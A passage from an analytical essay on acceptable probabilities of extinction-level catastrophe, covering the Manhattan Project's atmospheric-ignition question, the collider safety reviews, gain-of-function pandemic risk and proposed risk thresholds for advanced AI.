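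Sunstein's conclusion seems right for a loss that large. If two-thirds of a country's people died, hospitals, courts and food supplies would fail, and many of the survivors would die too. But an analyst can include those later deaths in *N* and count the damage to institutions separately, without valuing anyone's life more highly. This also avoids applying a weight meant for national collapse to a train crash. For most industrial accidents, a regulator could then count each death equally and add any further harm the accident was likely to cause.

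### The step from near-extinction to extinction

*N*^*a* is of limited use for extinction because its result depends heavily on *a* when *N* is large. With 8.2 billion deaths, the tolerable frequency is about 3,700 times lower if *a* is 1.2 than if it is 0.84. Experiments about accidents with a few hundred deaths can't establish which value to use when everyone on Earth would die.

The formula also counts only deaths and leaves out the loss of humanity's future, which mattered most to Parfit. Schubert and colleagues tested his guess that most people would disagree with him. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Parfit's version had a nuclear war that killed 99%, but the researchers left out the cause and chose 80% to make recovery more plausible.

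Participants first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying or that between 80% and 100% dying. Anyone who chose the second considered extinction uniquely bad, since the first difference involves four times as many deaths.

The researchers put this question to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. They also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, mostly to check that the question could identify people who cared about extinction in particular. They randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider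 long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In the "utopia" version, any survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
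| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The table gives the percentage who thought the second step was greater, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected. In the basic version, 44 of the 257 British participants ranked them differently and were not asked the second question. If they are included, the share who considered extinction uniquely bad falls to 19%. In a separate American survey of 183 people, 22% did not call human extinction bad, so some of the unexpected rankings may have been sincere.

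Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the future. The zebra and sterility versions support the first part, because more people considered extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe did less direct harm to humans. In the United States, however, the difference between the sterility and basic versions was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.059). The reminder supports the second part, because in both countries it roughly doubled the percentage who considered extinction uniquely bad.

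The much larger effect of the utopia version is harder to apply to real decisions. Its participants were told that humanity would recover and that the future would be better in every conceivable way. People in the separate American survey expected a future about as good as the present. Someone who doubts that civilization would recover from losing 80% of its people, or who expects the future to be miserable, could share Parfit's values and still consider the first step greater.

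No reasonable value of *a* can represent Parfit's view. For the step from 80% to 100% to be greater than the step from zero to 80%, *a* would have to be above 3.1. With Parfit's original 99%, *a* would have to be about 69, and an accident that killed two people would then be as bad as 590 billion billion separate deaths. People who agree with Parfit do so because they count the loss of the future as well as the deaths, not because they are extremely averse to large accidents.

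None of these questions was about how large a chance of extinction people would accept, and none included a benefit in exchange for the risk. We can still use the answers to estimate a range for that chance if we assume that people weigh expected losses. Suppose a man would accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity in exchange for some benefit. If he thinks the difference between no catastrophe and this one is greater than the difference between this one and extinction, then he considers extinction less than twice as bad as the catastrophe. For the same benefit, his limit for the chance of extinction should then be between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000. If he cared only about his own survival, it would be 1 in 1,250.

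If he thinks the second step is greater, his limit for extinction should be below 1 in 2,000, but the answer doesn't show how far below. It could be 1 in 3,000 or 1 in a trillion, depending on how much he values the future. The original 1 in 1,000 is also only an assumption, and the study gives no basis for estimating the real figure.

The reminder's effect suggests that surveys about acceptable extinction risk could also be sensitive to wording. Many people might set a lower limit after reading a few sentences about humanity's future than after thinking only about the deaths. Schubert and colleagues suspect that more reflection would lead more people to consider extinction uniquely bad. In the British and American samples, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to hold that view, though this correlation doesn't show that reflection would change anyone's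 mind.

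## Physics experiments, pathogen research and the chance of killing everyone, 1942–2026

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so if a bomb made the air hot enough, the fusing nitrogen might heat the air around it and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe worked through the physics and, as he recalled in a 1991 interview, found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" (Horgan 2015, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

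### Would the air burn?

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report of 1946, a year after the first bomb test. For the fire to spread, fusion has to heat the air faster than the air loses energy. The air loses energy mainly through X-rays, which hot electrons give off and which escape because air is transparent to them. They compared the two rates at each temperature by dividing the loss by the gain. They called the result the "safety factor", and a value above 1 means the fire goes out.

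Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) assumed that every pair that collided would do so. Even then, the safety factor, which is the rate at which the heated air would lose energy divided by the rate at which fusion would release it, was never lower than about 1.6, at a little over 100 billion degrees. That margin would be thin if a bomb could make the air that hot, but heating a ball of air roughly 100 metres across to that temperature would take about 1,500 tonnes of fissile material, even if all of it were consumed and no energy were wasted. The bomb tested in 1945 held about six kilograms of plutonium.

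The physicists still asked for more work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) report in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the fusion rates, without directly telling the experimenters what the measurements were for. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the physicists had assumed in LA-602.

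The calculation was reassuring, but Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the chance of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. This makes the best-known figure for that chance puzzling.

### Compton's three in a million

The number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". The calculated chance was slightly less, and the project continued. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage.

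If the story is true, it is a rare case of someone setting a limit on the acceptable risk of extinction and then applying it. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

There are good reasons to doubt it. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was impossible, not improbable. When Kent asked him about it through an intermediary in 2000, he suggested instead that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Only the second explanation implies that Compton gave the figure. In the 1991 interview, Bethe added that Compton had never seen the calculations. Bethe's language had also hardened over the years. Time once reported him telling a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed only "extremely unlikely".

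Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future. That is a reasonable inference, though Compton lived only three years after the article appeared. The article is also inconsistent, because it has Compton saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, which suggests he would accept no risk at all. The figure has changed in retelling too. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of what Buck wrote.

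The three-in-a-million figure is therefore poor evidence of any rule the Manhattan Project followed. At most, it shows what a senior physicist, looking back after 14 years, thought would sound reasonable. Kent notes that the figure caused no controversy among the magazine's readers.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. That July *Scientific American* printed a letter about whether the machine might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but newspapers reported the idea. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the laboratory's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Wit Busza,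 Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, to review the danger.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how a strangelet could destroy the Earth. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. If the result were still negative, it would absorb another. At about a third of a billionth of a gram, it would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth, where it would keep absorbing matter until the planet was a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather electrons and stay in the surrounding material like an ordinary atom.

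*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised Brookhaven review by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for a strangelet disaster. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) must last long enough to be dangerous, their stable form must be negatively charged, and gold collisions must be able to make them. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely. Experiments at lower energies had also looked for strangelets and found none, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008).

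The reviewers also tried to use observations to set an upper limit on the risk. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. Iron nuclei from space strike iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 60 billion times a second at relevant energies, or about 10²⁸ times over the Moon's life. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. The Moon has survived, so the chance that any one collision makes a dangerous strangelet should be tiny.

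RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon, a strangelet might instead be moving so fast that it would break up before it stopped. Dar and colleagues therefore looked at head-on collisions between pairs of cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these would drift in interstellar gas until it collapsed into new stars, then consume those stars in something like a supernova. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae in a thousand years. If strangelets could add at most 50% to that number, the chance per collision is below 10⁻¹⁹, or one in ten billion billion. At 20 billion collisions a year, RHIC's ten-year risk is then below two in 100 million.

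| Evidence | Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe in ten years | Expected deaths at the bound, with 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, rapid destruction | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Supernovae, very slow destruction | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, less favourable assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, least favourable assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

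The Moon figures come from the revised review. The first version gave figures ten times as high and described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

### Kent's objections

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, accepted that RHIC posed no risk if current theory was right, and he did not claim that it was dangerous. He objected that both groups had first presented the bounds as reassuring in themselves, when the bounds were far too weak for that.

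Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their upper bound on the risk, derived from supernovae, is two in a billion per year. If the real risk were that high, a run of 500 million years would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven review called this bound 100 million times lower than safety required, but a risk 100 million times as high would probably have destroyed the Earth within about five years.

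Kent judges a bound by asking whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk was exactly that large. Multiplying the main supernova bound by the world's population gives 120 expected deaths, and he thinks it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the bound, called the multiplication "absurd". It is hard to see why, since regulators multiply probabilities by deaths whenever they weigh a safety measure against its cost. He could fairly have said that 120 was only the upper limit from the supernova evidence, and that the number expected from theory was at or near zero.

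The bounds were also less certain than they looked. In a note added in 2015, Kent observed that the Moon figures correspond to a risk at which cosmic rays would have made an average of one dangerous strangelet in the Moon's lifetime. Even at that risk, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so 95% confidence requires bounds about three times as high.

*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) argued that the empirical bounds might even fail altogether. Jaffe and colleagues accepted in their revision that both kinds of bound had loopholes. For example, a strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second might decay in space before reaching a star but still survive long enough to do damage on Earth. They removed the reassuring language and said that they were not attempting to decide what risk was acceptable. They also replied, fairly,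 that no observation can set a limit if critics may assume whatever physics they need to escape it, and that finding a loophole in the evidence doesn't make a strangelet more likely.

Brookhaven started RHIC in 2000. Kent believed that the US government had authorized it partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the revision. Johnson (2016), a law professor, reports in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that Brookhaven later upgraded the collider and extended its programme without a new safety assessment, although the risk bounds covered only ten years. Johnson contrasts this with the treatment of private companies. US agencies often step in when a company's activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, but the law largely leaves agencies to judge the risks of their own experiments.

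### From five deaths to everyone

Kent then tried to work out what the limit should be. He started from the UK National Radiological Protection Board's rules for burying radioactive waste. These capped the yearly risk of serious harm at one in 100,000 and required operators to keep reducing it until it was below one in a million. A separate limit of one in a million a year applied to unlikely natural events that could cause serious harm. Kent judged that a typical event of this kind would kill fewer than ten people. He took the policy to mean that a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people was unacceptable.

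Killing all 6 billion people then alive would mean 1.2 billion times as many deaths. If the harm grows at least in proportion to the deaths, the acceptable probability must shrink by at least the same factor:

10⁻⁶ ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year

Kent rounds this to 10⁻¹⁵, one in a million billion. He says the limit should be far lower, because society should treat the death of everyone as worse than 1.2 billion accidents that each kill five people.

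That last step is less secure than Kent supposed. He assumes that *a* in the *N*^*a* model is at least 1, but many experiments have found catastrophe acceptance, which implies an *a* below 1. If *a* is 0.84, as in Rheinberger's study of road accidents, Kent's limit rises to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If *a* is 2, it falls to 7 × 10⁻²⁵. His starting point is also debatable. The general cap on the risk from a waste site was one in 100,000, and using that figure would make his limit ten times higher.

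Kent also counted future lives. If 10 billion people live on Earth at any time, each for a century, and humanity lasts the billion years the planet has left, 10¹⁷ people will live in that time. That is 10 million times his round figure for the present population, so the limit drops to 10⁻²². He admits that this is crude and that it won't persuade anyone who considers extinction little worse than near-extinction. Judging by responses to the basic version of Schubert and colleagues' question, many people may hold that view.

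The British and Dutch F–N lines can be extended in the same way, although neither government intended them for this scale. The British criterion at a slope of −1 is *F* = 0.01/*N*. For *N* = 8.2 billion, it allows a yearly chance of 1.2 × 10⁻¹², or one in 820 billion. The Dutch line, *F* = 0.001/*N*², allows 1.5 × 10⁻²³.

Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, calculated acceptable risk from three obligations instead of existing rules. He called these the fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options criteria. All three gave an acceptable risk of 10⁻²⁰ or lower.

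A duty to future people does not have to be so strict. Suppose we owe our descendants a 99% chance that humanity will last another billion years. A constant extinction risk of one in 100 billion a year would meet that duty. Tonn's figure, read as a yearly one, is a billion times stricter. People could decide that the duty requires something so close to certainty, but that would be a choice, like the one between the "balanced" and "emphasized" policies for reactors.

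People involved in policy at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had discussed a much laxer standard, the "asteroid test". An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might wipe us out. Under this test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than that natural one. Kent puts the natural risk at about one in a billion a year, allowing for the chance that some people would survive. He objects that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by noting how many die of natural causes. RHIC's main supernova bound, at two in a billion a year, would have failed even this test.

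| Basis for the limit | Highest acceptable yearly chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths at that limit, with 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ | 8 a year |
| British criterion extended at slope −1 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | One in 100 years |
| Kent, present lives only | Far below 10⁻¹⁵ | Far fewer than one in 120,000 years |
| Tonn, read as a yearly figure | 10⁻²⁰ or lower | At most one in 12 billion years |
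| Kent, with future lives | Far below 10⁻²² | Far fewer than one in 1.2 trillion years |
| Dutch line extended | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | One in 8 trillion years |

The British and Dutch limits differ by a factor of 100 at ten deaths and by about 80 billion when extrapolated to the death of everyone. The gap grows because the two limits have different slopes, which are extended across nine powers of ten in the number of deaths. Neither extrapolated figure shows what British or Dutch people would accept. Compton's limit of three in a million, for a single test, is thousands of times higher than any in the table.

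### When the safety argument may be wrong

Most of these limits are too low to verify by experience. Ruling out a yearly risk of 10⁻¹⁵ that way would take roughly a million billion years of safe operation, more than 70,000 times the age of the universe. Kent anticipated the objection that his limits were "impossibly Utopian" and would halt progress. He replied that critics should first give specific examples, and that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on RHIC's risk considerably.

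Natural experiments can help put an upper limit on a risk if there have been enough of them. Besides strangelets, the Brookhaven reviewers considered whether a collision might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had calculated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number gives a risk of at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶, far below every limit in the table.

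But this bound has a weakness that the lunar one lacks. We could still be here to notice if strangelets had destroyed the Moon, but nobody would have survived a change in empty space nearby. As Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in *Nature* in 2005, our own survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

A more general problem is that any such calculation may contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg split the chance of disaster into two parts:

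P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at 10⁻²⁰, but one such report in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and the risk is one in a billion if this one does. The possibility of a flaw contributes 10⁻¹² to the overall risk, while the case where the report is sound contributes only about 10⁻²⁰. The overall risk is therefore about 100 million times the report's figure, and refining the calculation to 10⁻³⁰ would make almost no difference. A risk of 10⁻¹² would fall just below the extended British line but would be at least 1,000 times Kent's limit.

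Experts do make errors of this kind. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in the fuel would behave.

The one in a billion is the hardest number in the example to defend, because nobody knows how to calculate the risk that remains if an argument fails. Jaffe and colleagues would say that this risk is minute for RHIC, because several independent theoretical arguments would all have to be wrong at once. That is a good reply to the extent that the arguments are independent. Kent warns that the observational bounds rest partly on the same theory, so one misunderstanding could undermine both the bounds and the theoretical arguments.

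Refusing the experiment could also exceed a limit of 10⁻¹⁵. If basic physics has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a discovery that one day saves humanity, cancelling the collider raises the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹², a thousand times Kent's limit. Kent grants that such benefits may not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵, though he adds that research could equally turn up something harmful. Both sides are guessing at this scale, so a threshold doesn't settle which guess to act on.

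### Who decided about the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider reaches far higher energies than RHIC, and by 2008 people feared that it would make microscopic black holes as well as strangelets. CERN appointed five physicists, mostly its own theorists, to reassess the danger, and they found no basis for concern. They calculated that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 of the collider's whole research programmes.

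A black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to fly straight through the Earth, while a slower one made in a collider might stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole and have survived for a very long time.

CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a panel of outside scientists that advises the council of member states, endorsed the safety report, and the laboratory circulated the collider's first beam that September. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg thought the safety work thorough but not infallible. Kent had asked for risk limits agreed in advance and for experts with no stake in the experiment. Nobody stated a maximum acceptable probability, and the committee's members were physicists who had good reason to want the collider's results.

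Two men sued in Hawaii to stop the collider, and the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the physics. Johnson wants American judges to hear such cases when a government agency creates the danger, because he thinks agencies are likely to misjudge the risks of their own research. A judge hearing such a case would still need some idea of how much risk is too much.

### Making viruses more contagious

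In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Supporters said such "gain-of-function" research would show which mutations to watch for and help with vaccines. Critics feared an altered virus would escape. A pandemic would be very unlikely to kill everyone, but laboratory accidents, unlike strangelets, had happened before, so researchers could base their risk estimates on records of them.

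Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk of a laboratory accident causing a pandemic in a 2014 paper, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. American high-containment laboratories had reported four accidental infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. They put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

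The extended British line would allow an accident that killed 2 million people about once in 200 million years. Even the lower estimate of one pandemic in 10,000 years is 20,000 times that rate. The research could still be worth the risk if it saved enough lives. If flu pandemics killed an average of 100,000 people a year, a laboratory whose accidents were expected to kill 2,000 people a year would have to prevent 2% of the flu deaths to save as many people as it killed.

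Fouchier replied in 2015, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, that the average laboratory was the wrong comparison. His own laboratory had extra containment, and its staff had special training, vaccination and access to antiviral drugs and quarantine. After adjusting for each safeguard, he estimated that the expected wait for an outbreak was longer than the age of the Earth.

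Fouchier was right that a well-run flu laboratory may be much safer than average. But a careless worker or a mislabelled sample can defeat several safeguards at once. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. Even a one-in-a-million chance per year of a mishap that Fouchier's calculation left out would be thousands of times larger than the risk he calculated.

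The US government paused funding for some of this work in October 2014, and the National Institutes of Health commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess it. Gryphon's *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016) mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones instead of estimating the absolute chance of a pandemic, because there was too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. The analysis therefore identified which experiments added most to the risk, such as making certain flu viruses or coronaviruses more transmissible, but could not show whether the risk from any of them was acceptable. Gryphon had also not been given a threshold for acceptable risk.

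The US government never set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept from pathogen research. Its biosecurity advisory board concluded in 2016 that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits would not justify their risks, but gave no figure. Under the framework that ended the funding pause in December 2017, reviewers were to judge whether the benefits justified the risks. The broader policy that the White House issued in May 2024 also had no numerical limit.

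That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House wrote a stricter policy, due within 120 days. The White House missed that deadline in September. The order covers, among other things, work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible if it could have "significant societal consequences", but sets no minimum likelihood for those consequences.

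## Thresholds proposed for advanced AI by experts, companies and governments

No government has set a maximum probability for an AI catastrophe, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has suggested one. On 2 December 2025 he testified before trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said people would accept an extinction risk of about one in 100 million per year. He wanted AI to be no more dangerous than asteroids and other background risks.

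Russell also derives a limit from nuclear power in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He argues that if we accept a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The asteroid comparison gives a similar figure, since Kent put the asteroid risk at about one in a billion a year.

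### From a meltdown to extinction

The nuclear argument depends heavily on its starting figure. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports that Russell used a meltdown risk of one in a million a year, ten times the figure above. The US regulator's 1982 draft guideline allowed a large core melt once in 10,000 reactor-years. If that limit is made stricter by Russell's factor of 10 to 100, the acceptable extinction risk is between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year.

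It is also unclear why extinction should be only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, killing all 8.2 billion would mean 8.2 million times as many deaths, and a proportionally lower limit for extinction would be about one in 80 trillion a year. Russell's proposed limit of one in 100 million a year allows 82 expected deaths a year and is at least ten million times as lax as the limit Kent wanted for colliders, though it can sound impossibly strict to people who build AI.

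Russell's claims about how far AI exceeds the limit are harder to follow. He said in December that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which matches his range only if the current risk is about 0.1% a year. In February 2026, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he compared AI with a nuclear limit of one in ten million and said "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". Even certain catastrophe would exceed that limit by a factor of only ten million. His factors would fit a risk of 10% to 50% and a limit of one in 100 million, but that would compare a total risk with a yearly one.

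In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% over the next decade. That is about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's annual limit. The arithmetic is loose, but the gap is so large on any of these calculations that anyone who accepts both the estimate and the limit would have to consider the risk unacceptable.

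### Tegmark and the Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark has revived the story that Arthur Compton approved the first atomic bomb test only because the chance of igniting the air was small enough. In a 2025 paper, Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. He wants companies to calculate it before they build such a system. His own calculation gave 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hopes a method shared by several companies would create political pressure for safety rules.

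The Compton constant estimates risk but doesn't set an acceptable level, so any threshold has to come from Compton's own figure. That figure is one in three million in the Guardian article archived as News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, but three in a million according to Pearl Buck. Tegmark's 90% estimate for losing control of an AI is 2.7 million times the first figure and 300,000 times the second. Losing control is not the same as extinction, since some people might survive it.

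Russell's limits are yearly, while Compton's was for a single test. The table compares them over ten years, adding up the yearly risk Russell would allow and counting Compton's test once.

| Limit | As stated | Total chance over ten years | Expected deaths, with 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, stricter end of his range | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 million | 82 |
| Russell, court testimony | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 10 million | 820 |
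| Compton, as the Guardian gave it | 1 in 3 million, once | 1 in 3 million | 2,700 |
| Compton, as Buck gave it | 3 in a million, once | 3 in a million | 25,000 |

AI companies release new systems every few months, so a limit applied separately to each release could allow much more risk in total. If a company applied Buck's figure to each of 30 releases in a decade, the total risk could reach about nine in 100,000.

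*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) uses the example of a taxi ride instead of an official limit. The driver offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including the passenger's two closest relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse, which seems right, but the benefit is tiny. For someone with 40 years to live, five minutes is about a four-millionth of the time left, so even a one-in-a-million risk would be a bad trade. If one of the relatives were having a heart attack, the passenger might reasonably accept the 1% risk. The example shows that people shouldn't take such a risk for very little, but it doesn't settle how much risk they should accept for a cure for cancer.

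### Using a risk limit to set a capability limit

Stuart Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence (*Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*). Developers would have to show that a system met that level before releasing it, as aircraft makers do. This requires someone to estimate the risk, and Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, think nobody can yet do this reliably. They recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and base most decisions on tests for those capabilities.

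Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills thousands. It assumes that 100 people a year attempt such an attack and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The risk without AI is then 1 in 10,000 a year. A model that doubled each attacker's chance would use up the whole allowance, so the company would set its capability threshold there. A stronger model that tripled each attacker's chance would add 2 in 10,000, so it would need safeguards. If the safeguards stopped nine out of ten attackers from getting any help, the added risk would fall to 2 in 100,000, and the company could release the model.

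Starting with the harm has several advantages. Koessler and colleagues point out that separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may allow very different levels of risk, while expected deaths can be compared across both. Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that its test results are acceptable after seeing them. And a regulator can limit harm without prescribing safeguards that may soon be out of date.

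The result depends on assumptions that are hard to get right, such as how many people attempt an attack each year. The stronger model passes without any safeguards if only ten people do, but fails even with safeguards if 1,000 do. An AI company has little idea how many would-be attackers there are. Intelligence agencies may know more about that, but they know less about the model. Koessler and colleagues add that there are few past incidents to study and that researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail.

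Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting an attack into steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and asking different people to assess each one. This makes it harder for one person to choose a convenient total, but the steps may not be independent, just as the two reactor pumps with a shared electricity supply were not. Five steps with a 10% chance each give an overall chance of 1 in 100,000 if they are independent. If an AI that can help with one step can usually help with all five, the overall chance could be close to 10%.

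Because of this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to tell its board or run more tests. They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that seemed too lax, if the benefits were large or the risk estimate looked unreliable. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it weakens one of their best arguments for risk thresholds, because a company that wants to go ahead can nearly always find a reason to distrust an AI risk estimate.

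Limits in other industries vary too widely to suggest an obvious number for AI. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, but they encourage companies to start experimenting with limits.

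### A tolerance that society has agreed to

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, object in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have already taken over the choice of how much risk to tolerate. They argue that a safety assessment means little until society has agreed on that level of risk. Engineers in other industries write a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers have borrowed this term and others, such as "red-teaming", without an agreed risk tolerance for judging the results. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism".

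They draw on Chauncey Starr, who thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. They accuse AI developers of using a supposed arms race with China and speculative fears of extinction to justify weaker standards, particularly for military systems. They also reject average human performance as a standard because AI fails differently from people. For example, a human radar operator who misreads a signal makes one mistake, but identical AI systems might all misread it at once.

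They are right that nobody has agreed on how much risk from AI to tolerate, but their claim that American safety thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation is too generous. Specialists and organized groups filled most of the places at the nuclear regulator's 1981 workshops. Fear of extinction also does not always lead to lower standards, since it is Russell's reason for demanding much stricter ones.

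The older limits would also need adapting for advanced AI. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Starr's upper limit for nuclear power, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 per person. Applied to a hazard that would kill everyone at once, this limit would allow 820,000 expected deaths a year and a roughly even chance of extinction within 7,000 years.

### What governments and companies have adopted

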